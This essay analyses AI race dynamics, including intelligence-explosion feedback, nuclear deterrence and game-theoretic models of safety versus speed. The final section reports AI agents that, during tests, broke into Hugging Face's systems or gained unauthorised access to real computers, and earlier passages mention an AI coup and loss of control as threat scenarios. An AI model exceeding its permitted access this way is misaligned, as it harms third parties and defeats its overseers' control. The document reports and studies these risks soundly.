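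The example also assumes that the faster pace lasts, that the leader can still control its systems, and that "1,000 times as capable" has a clear meaning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how hard such measures are to interpret. Engineers often rate a system by how long it runs between failures. Suppose one AI fails once in 100 tasks and its successor once in 100,000. By that measure the successor is 1,000 times better, yet its success rate has risen only from 99% to 99.999%. The improvement would make very little difference to drafting letters, though it would matter enormously for controlling a power station.

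Even so, Ord expects this kind of feedback to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that one of them takes everything. He also points out that the feedback would not have to keep accelerating to be dangerous, since a steady tenfold increase in speed would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show a steep rise in their use of AI in research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its systems did 1% of this work largely by themselves in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February to about $600 by late August, according to a company chart that the software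 developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. However, these figures measure use, and a researcher can spend $600 a day on agents without getting results much sooner.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of the feedback itself. They asked whether better AI does enough for research to keep progress accelerating without any extra people or chips. Their answer combines three links:

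1. Research effort improves methods. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they take a given increase in effort to bring an equal increase in efficiency.
2. Better methods improve AI. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.
3. Better AI adds to research effort. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, which works out at about 15% per point.

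The first two links come from past data, so the remaining question is whether the third reaches 15% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

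Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback cannot yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But the figure is an average over more than a year, so the recent figure could be much higher. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

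Experiments testing AI systems on AI research have given mixed results. In one public contest, people had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a heavily optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000 to improve it further, but they contributed little. People may have already found the improvements that AI is best at finding. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, which is meant to capture the common observation that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit.

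Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, are more concerned about what happens once AI can do all the research. They calculate that a single leading developer's chips could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. Each advance would give the developer more effective AI researchers but leave them harder problems. A quantity called *r* compares these two effects. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

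Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback is still too weak when people do much of the work. The values of *r* describe a future in which people do none of it, so the two results are compatible.

### What could slow an intelligence explosion

Limits on how fast AI can improve would probably keep a lead from becoming lasting dominance. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on growth that has not been shown to be likely. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among several sceptics who make this complaint. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow stage can hold up an entire process, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

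Chess is a standard example of the last point. Computing power has grown exponentially, while the ratings of chess programs have risen by a roughly constant amount each year. But Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially. Chess can therefore support either side.

The evidence on bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. Developers test new methods by running experiments, and the limited data available suggest that if those experiments must grow in step with the largest models, AI could not cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Installing new chips depends on politics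 as well as engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

Ord's main contribution is to show how much depends on what he calls the generation time, the time between one AI system and the better system it helps to build. In an old thought experiment, AI systems working as researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, in theory their speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, chips take time to make and models take time to train, so Ord expects the generation time to reach some minimum. Progress would then settle at a fast but steady rate, and later level off as the systems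 approached a limit.

If progress levels off at a limit that the leader cannot pass for some years, the follower can catch up. The leader would have to use its advantage before then to disarm its rival or prevent it from building the same systems.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

China and Russia can destroy American cities with nuclear weapons even if they lose every battle. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AGI is unlikely to change this. The country leading in AGI would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

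A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If it had to destroy 100 targets, with an independent 99% chance of success against each, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. One surviving submarine might be able to destroy several cities. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could give its owner a reliable estimate of the odds.

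The rival would also respond, and most of its options do not require AGI. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose routes for its launchers by tossing coins, which no intelligence could predict without seeing the coins. Another political scientist suggested to Fearon that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy submarine could follow them. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs instead. Fearon appears to doubt that AGI could detect all the smuggling too.

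Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. The United States has never been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, despite having an economy hundreds of times larger. Fearon sees no reason why North Korea would become easier to invade if AGI made the American economy ten times bigger.

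The best reply is that countermeasures work only if the rival has them in place when it needs them. A government can order new decoys quickly, but new submarines take many years. A leader whose AI improved as fast as in the example above might find a weakness before its rival knew what to defend. Fearon accepts that delays could matter, and that a country able to disable its rival's military computers while protecting its own would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a short time. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, though he considers this fanciful.

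Fearon makes a strong case that no country leading in AI could be confident of disarming Russia. The case is somewhat weaker for China, which has far fewer warheads. Deterrence protects only what a country would risk nuclear war to keep, so China could remain independent and still lose disputed islands, foreign markets and most of its influence abroad.

### Leaks and copies

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. It ended so soon partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed in 1949. But Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, whereas a thief who took the parameters of an AI model could use it as soon as they had enough chips to run it.

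Theft could undo even the factor of 1,000. If the follower stole the leader's newest model at the end of the fourth month, it would catch up that day and could use the model to speed up its own research, which would break the assumption that the follower stays slow. Copying what others publish has a similar but weaker effect. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones.

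Supporters of racing reply that a leader can protect its models, and that a copy is less useful to a country with fewer chips. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, the follower could run only a fifth as many AI researchers and would soon fall behind again. At the faster pace, a stolen model would be half as capable as the leader's newest one after twelve days, so the follower would have to steal repeatedly. Rivals also cannot train on the outputs of a system they never see. Chan and colleagues warn that research could become largely automated inside a company without outsiders noticing.

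But secrecy would make it harder to pay for chips. Developers fund them partly by selling access to their models, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this income as a feedback loop of its own. A company that kept its best model to itself for a year would lose revenue to competitors, who could spend it on chips. A government might cover the loss, but the project would then be much harder to hide.

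### From a design to a weapon

Even if an AI designs an excellent drone, the drone still has to be built. Fearon points out that a new weapon needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions, over which parts of the government and the armed forces will disagree. Chan and colleagues add that new technologies depend on experiments and supplies of specialised materials, both of which take time however quickly the AI designs. The United States had this problem with the atomic bomb, since it had only a small number of them in the first years after the Second World War.

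These delays give the follower time to copy the design or find a defence. They also mean that the country with the best AI may not gain the most militarily. Fearon suspects that the greatest advantage will go to the country that uses AGI to make its arms industry far more productive, and that doing so depends more on competent government and industry than on the AI. If so, China's strength in robots and other manufactured goods could partly make up for weaker models.

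Software is an exception. A cyberattack requires no factory, and an army can use a new method of attack on the day its AI discovers it. AI may also become superhuman at hacking well before it can do everything else, because a program can check immediately whether an attack has worked. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as their example of how a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. The same AI can also find and repair weaknesses, so the advantage might last only until the rival had a comparable AI defending its networks. A country could do great damage in that time, but would struggle to hold a rival's territory by cyberattack alone.

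### Outcomes without a single victor

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND paper, describes eight possible futures. One of the main differences is whether a few large projects or many smaller ones develop AGI. Some futures have a clear winner. Others include a new cold war between the United States and China, a world in which many states and private groups have AGI, and a coup by the AI systems themselves. The scenarios are illustrations, so the number that share an outcome does not indicate how likely that outcome is.

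One would expect a cold war if the follower sped up soon after the leader and both kept their nuclear deterrents. If AGI became cheap and easy to copy, many groups would have it. Fearon's greatest worry is that individuals and small groups could then make biological or chemical weapons. A coup would require an AI that was powerful enough to dominate the world and that its makers could not control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that systems able to build their own successors might increase this danger.

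Partial dominance seems more plausible than either world conquest or a return to the present balance. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and some others have a nuclear-armed ally. Fearon's argument does not apply to the rest, which have no nuclear deterrent. Even if a leader in AI could not disarm Russia or China, it might still decide which technologies, weapons and forms of government most of the world could have.

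## What models of technology races predict about safety

Competitors have a reason to cut corners on safety if they believe a lead in AI would bring dominance, whether or not they are right. Economists and political scientists use mathematical models to work out how much safety competitors would give up, and what might stop them from doing so. A model reduces a race to a few quantities, such as the size of the lead and how bad it would be to lose. Its solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

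### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

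The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. At a level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner deploys an AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival. With an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

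Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the follower might then overtake it by taking fewer. The leader can work out how careful it can afford to be:

1. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability *d* and the enmity between the teams *e*. To finish first, the follower must set its own safety level just below *s* − *d*.
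2. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, which is the chance that its own AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. The follower stays behind if *s* − *d* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake with a safety level of nearly 0.3. The follower would prefer that nearly 30% chance of its own success to a 50% chance of the leader's success, which it values half as much.

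The formula supports the argument that a lead gives a team time to work on safety. But halving the enmity raises the winner's safety level as much as doubling the lead. If the two teams are exactly level, the lead is zero and so is the winner's safety level, which makes disaster certain.

### Does it help to know how a rival is doing?

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, letting rivals see each other's progress can make a race more dangerous, although people usually assume it would calm them. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability improves its chance of winning only slightly by cutting its precautions a little. If both teams learn that one is just behind the other, each knows that a small cut could decide the race.

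The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an upper limit. When the limit is higher, capability usually decides the race, so teams gain less by cutting corners on safety.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability up to 1 |
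|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 42% |

In both cases, the race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability. In the second case, though, making both capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. A team that knows only that it is weak will take large risks, whereas public information may reveal a gap wide enough for the leader to be more careful. Complete ignorance is no longer realistic, however. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which methods would work, but developers can now test each other's released models.

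More competitors usually increase the risk. Under the conditions in the first column, with all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 42% to 67%. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

These results assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. In its model, the chance of winning depends on the gap between two states' scores and on how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 88% when it is 10, and almost 100% when it is 30.

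Luck makes a close race much less dangerous. When two states know that they are equally capable, the formulas imply that each will choose a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, again capped at 1. With an enmity of 1, they take full precautions if decisiveness is 2, but their safety level is 0.5 if decisiveness is 4 and 0.2 if it is 10. Armstrong and colleagues predicted certain disaster for a tie in the extreme case, where the slightest advantage decides the winner.

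Openness is also safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, a state gains little from cutting safety slightly, even if its rival is close, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap matters more. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

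A race is likely to be decisive if the technology improves on an existing one in well-understood steps. The AI race is probably decisive if developers can reach AGI by adding compute to current methods. If AGI instead requires an idea nobody has had yet, luck matters more, and states risk less by revealing their capabilities to one another.

### When safer technology increases the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gradually learn how a dangerous technology works. At each stage a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

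Safety research makes a given AI system less dangerous, but it can also lead a state to deploy a system it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a powerful military AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one has a 5% chance, so a cautious government deploys the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 15%. If that is low enough for the government to switch, the risk of disaster triples from 5% to 15%. Switching reduces the risk only if researchers get the powerful system's risk below 5%.

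This problem is smaller between bitter enemies. They might have deployed the powerful version even at a 30% risk, in which case any safety improvement reduces the risk. But enmity never makes the race safer in this model, because it is why they cut corners.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one. A state that is far behind may give up, and one that doesn't mind losing very much can wait. The most dangerous follower is close enough to win if it cuts corners on safety, but not if it is careful, and badly wants to avoid losing. If such a state catches up, the risk falls because it no longer needs to cut corners to have a chance of winning.

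This complicates the case for chip controls as a safety measure. They might discourage China from racing if they put it far behind, but if they left it only a few months behind and afraid of what the United States would do with its lead, China could be more reckless than if the two countries were level.

### Can a catastrophe be too large to deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a possible disaster makes no difference to whether states stop racing, because a state would suffer it whichever side caused it.

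Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and that deployment costs 10. Whichever state deploys it, there is a 50% chance that the AI escapes control, in which case neither state benefits and each loses 500. A state that deploys first can expect 50 − 250 − 10, or −210. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −250. Both outcomes are terrible, but going first is better by 40. If each state would lose 5,000 instead, the figures become −2,460 and −2,500, and going first is still better by 40. The size of the loss doesn't affect the comparison because a state expects the same loss whichever state deploys first.

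Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which a state would deploy AGI despite expecting to lose by it. In this example, it covers any prize worth between 20 and 520. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 5,000, it covers any prize worth between 20 and 5,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which racing is irrational for everyone, without slowing the race.

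The incentive is even stronger for a state that thinks its rival is careless. If it believes its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, going first also lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth another 50. This benefit grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may be the most eager to build it first. By the same calculation, a state that considered its rival more careful would have a reason to hold back.

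The weak point of Tan's model is that the only alternative to going first is letting the rival go first. It omits the option of neither state deploying AGI, which would give both zero, far better than −210. To explain why fear of nuclear war deters a first strike, Tan compares striking with continued peace. The same comparison for AGI would make the size of an AI catastrophe matter again. Tan defends the difference by saying that his model describes a race already under way, while the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that a large enough danger could produce cooperation, modelled the choice before a race begins.

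The model therefore describes what happens once each state is sure the other will not stop. It also gives both states' AI the same chance of being safe at the moment of decision, although Tan assumes safety improves with time. If one state's restraint led its rival to wait another year, the rival's AI would be safer and the catastrophe would no longer cancel out.

Tan's most useful suggestion is to make defeat less harmful to the loser. If the winner had to share the benefits equally, neither state would have any reason to go first. In the example above, the loser would need to receive about 49% of the benefits to ensure that the states deployed AGI only when their combined expected gain was positive. But a winner with overwhelming power could break its promise to share.

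### Four outcomes, depending on how bad losing control would be

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each of two countries either races or pauses to make its systems as safe as possible. A country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but is less likely to if the other races. The main quantity is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence divided by the benefit of winning safely. A value of 3 means that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

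The model has four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In Trust, the countries face a trust dilemma, and each will pause if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause even without that expectation.

Their formulas show where each world begins. The figures below are for a race in which the loser gains nothing from the winner's success and a lead predicts the winner fairly reliably. In the last column, one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

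| World | Cost of losing control, equal countries | Cost of losing control, one country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A government weighing human extinction against an ordinary geopolitical victory would presumably rate the harm far above 9 and pause whatever its rival did. In the model, a government therefore has a reason to race mainly if it doubts that losing control would be so harmful.

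The boundaries also depend on the assumption that a racing country has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds. Roussel and colleagues based this figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, while an earlier survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These answers concern advanced AI in general, so they are only a rough guide to the risk from two governments racing.

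The assumption has a large effect. If the risk from racing is 5%, equal countries can agree to pause only once the harm from losing control reaches 2.9, and they need to trust each other until it reaches 5.2. Part of the reason is that the precautions a country skips determine both its risk and its extra speed, so countries also gain less from racing when the risk is lower.

Countries are more willing to hold back when neither can be confident that racing would succeed. If a lead becomes half as reliable a guide to who will win, the boundaries for equal countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

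### When could competitors slow down together?

Amodei has called for AI developers to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took up this call in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asking when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other, which is closer to real AI development than a single decision to race or pause.

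Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady pace. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once either is, disaster can strike both at any moment. The rate of this risk, called the hazard, may increase as capability moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

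The firms are pacing when they advance together at exactly the speed of the threshold. Whether this can last depends on how the hazard compares with the growth they give up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, so a firm that paces gives up half a unit of capability per unit of time. Each unit of its own capability adds 2 to the growth rate of its profits, and each unit of its rival's capability subtracts 1.

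A firm that slows down alone therefore loses 0.5 × 2, or 1.0, from its growth. If its rival slows down too, it gets back 0.5 × 1, and the net loss is only 0.5. These two numbers divide the possible races into three regions:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, the growth lost by slowing down together outweighs the danger avoided. The firms race.
- If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, slowing down together is worthwhile, but slowing down alone is not. The firms may end up racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other.
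- If the hazard is above 1.0, a firm does better to slow down even if its rival does not. Pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

In general, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed at which the threshold rises, *α* is how much a firm's own capability adds to its growth, and *β* is how much its rival's capability subtracts from it.

The value of each course is its total future profits, discounted at a rate of 3 per unit of time, as a multiple of the current rate of profit. If both firms start at the threshold and the hazard is the same at any distance above it, joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) and joint racing is worth 1/(2 + hazard).

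| Hazard | Joint racing | Joint pacing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be about 16% better off if both paced, but they could still race because neither gains by slowing down alone. At a hazard of 0.3, both prefer to race, even though a hazard that never stops eventually makes disaster certain. They accept this because they care little about distant profits and would lose only profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

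Faster safety research reduces how much a firm gives up by pacing. If the threshold rose at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. This effect makes the result more encouraging than that of Stafford and colleagues.

An agreement to slow down may have to come before AI becomes dangerous, or very soon after. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the two firms are level but already above the threshold. If they stop and wait for safety research to catch up, they remain in danger while they wait and their capabilities don't grow. By the formulas, once they have raced beyond the threshold for more than about 0.12 units of time, they would rather keep racing than wait.

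If one firm is ahead, pacing means that the leader slows down or pauses while the follower continues at full speed. Once the follower catches up, they advance together. A company might accept this to avoid a disaster, but an American president would find it much harder to let China catch up.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

A firm that appears to be pacing might secretly be racing with models it has not released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. During the delay, a firm can cheat by racing unobserved. Its rival then notices and races too, but the cheating firm keeps the lead it has built.

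With a hazard of 0.9, pacing honestly is worth 0.400 to a firm. If the delay is 0.3 units of time, cheating is worth about 0.38, so the firm does better by pacing. If the delay is a full unit, cheating is worth 0.41 and the firms stop pacing. The longest delay at which they would still pace is about 0.61 units. At a hazard of 0.6, a race is less dangerous for the firms, and the limit is only about 0.09 units. Above a hazard of 1.0, the delay makes no difference, because each firm would slow down even without watching the other.

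Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting evaluators such as METR work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about a rival can increase the risk. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety they need to cut. Firms that can respond to each other can use it to detect cheating, and the threat of a response discourages cheating. Tan expects inspections to calm a race while AGI is distant, but if they revealed that one side was about to succeed, the other might deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat.

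### From companies to countries

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models companies, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Two companies that both improve their products can both earn more, but governments competing for power care more about their relative position. If a rival's progress harmed a state almost as much as its own progress helped it, the two would gain little if both raced, which favours restraint. Raising *β* from 1 to 1.8, for instance, lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.1. But racing also remains stable up to a hazard of 1.0, so the countries would have more to gain from an agreement but could still fail to reach one.

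The other important difference between companies and states makes restraint harder to sustain. A company that falls behind can still speed up, and in the middle region this threat deters its rival from cheating. A state that secretly gained a decisive strategic advantage could stop its rival from responding at all, so the threat of resuming the race deters cheating less the more decisive a lead would be.

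### What holds across the models

In all of these models, competition can lead rational players to take risks that they would all rather avoid, so a dangerous race does not require reckless leaders. Most of the models also predict that players take more risks when they have more to lose from a rival's victory. Making defeat less damaging is therefore one of the better-supported recommendations, although it is hard to see how governments could guarantee this.

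Other conclusions depend on how the modeller sets up the race. A close race is the most dangerous if a small lead is enough to win, but it can be safer than an unequal one if the follower is desperate. The prospect of a larger catastrophe deters racing only if mutual restraint is possible. More openness helps if rivals can still react to what they learn. Anyone who cites a model to support secrecy, chip controls or a pause is therefore relying on its assumptions about these points.

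None of these models can be used to estimate how dangerous the actual AI race is. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody knows where the safety threshold is or whether developers have already passed it. Most of the models also assume that slower development makes AI safer. Fudenberg and Koh, for instance, treat the threshold's speed as fixed, which leaves out the objection that slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

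The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and rivalries within a country can lead its government to act against the country's long-term interests. An American government might also want to pause while American companies continued to race one another, and none of these models includes both the race between countries and the race between companies within them.

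The models' biggest omission for the long-run trajectory of civilisation is what happens after the race. Armstrong and colleagues give every disaster the same value, zero, whether it sets humanity back by ten years or ends it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends two firms' profits, which could result from either human extinction or a worldwide ban on AI after a serious accident. The models also count a victory with obedient AI as a success, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else forever.

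## How developers and governments have behaved under competitive pressure

In the models, competitors take fewer precautions than they would alone. This prediction is hard to check against real conduct, because nobody can observe how careful OpenAI would have been without Anthropic, or the United States without China. The next best evidence is what developers and officials have given up for safety, what they have refused to give up, and which rival they had in mind.

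### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each one required, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the precautions for the next level in place before reaching it, regardless of what anyone else did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a new version that took effect on 24 February, omits that promise. Anthropic now argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise in anticipation of what rivals might do.

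Anthropic replaced its old promise to delay with two narrower ones about "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are well protected, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

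Suppose instead that Anthropic and a careless competitor reach that level in the same month. Neither promise would apply, so Anthropic could go ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution in this situation. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasoning. If it relied heavily on the argument that competitors' models were dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, would have to approve. Anthropic revised the policy again in July 2026 and kept an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

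The rivalry behind this change was mostly commercial. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed its decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its policy, Anthropic describes the problem as one among AI developers, and its closest competitors in February 2026 were American. Geopolitics may have contributed indirectly. Binding rules would have restrained all American developers equally, but American officials often cite China as a reason not to have them.

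A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had made its own precautions partly conditional, announcing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

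OpenAI's promise about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second adds less danger than it would have alone, and a third adds even less, so each developer could honestly judge its own contribution to be small. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and its promise to announce any adjustment makes quiet use less likely.

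These clauses allow less caution but don't prove that anyone has been less careful, though there is some evidence about conduct. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes only days with later models. Automated tests may account for part of the difference. In early 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI products. No Chinese competitor was involved, so this is an unusually clear example of commercial pressure.

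### What governments have done

American officials regularly name China when they argue against regulating AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws on the grounds that the United States was in a race with adversaries and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. When the heads of leading developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, he replied that "the only one that is happy about it is China", as quoted in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

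Competition with China may not be why the Trump administration has regulated AI lightly. Trump has also cut regulation in industries where China is hardly a rival. In January 2025 he ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for every new one they proposed. His administration would probably have regulated AI lightly in any case, but competition with China gave it an argument that appeals to people who do not otherwise dislike regulation.

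That argument has not always prevented regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, although its supporters had warned that state laws would help China. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier AI, which GovAI says built on developers' own safety policies. By August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026).

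China has required developers to submit public chatbots for a security assessment since August 2023, and much of that assessment concerns political content. The requirement shows that a government in a technological competition will delay products to protect something it values, in this case control over what people read. Beijing's limits on the agent OpenClaw are better evidence of concern about what AI systems themselves might do. Russia provides little evidence because its developers have no frontier models to hold back.

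### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers, also during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5.

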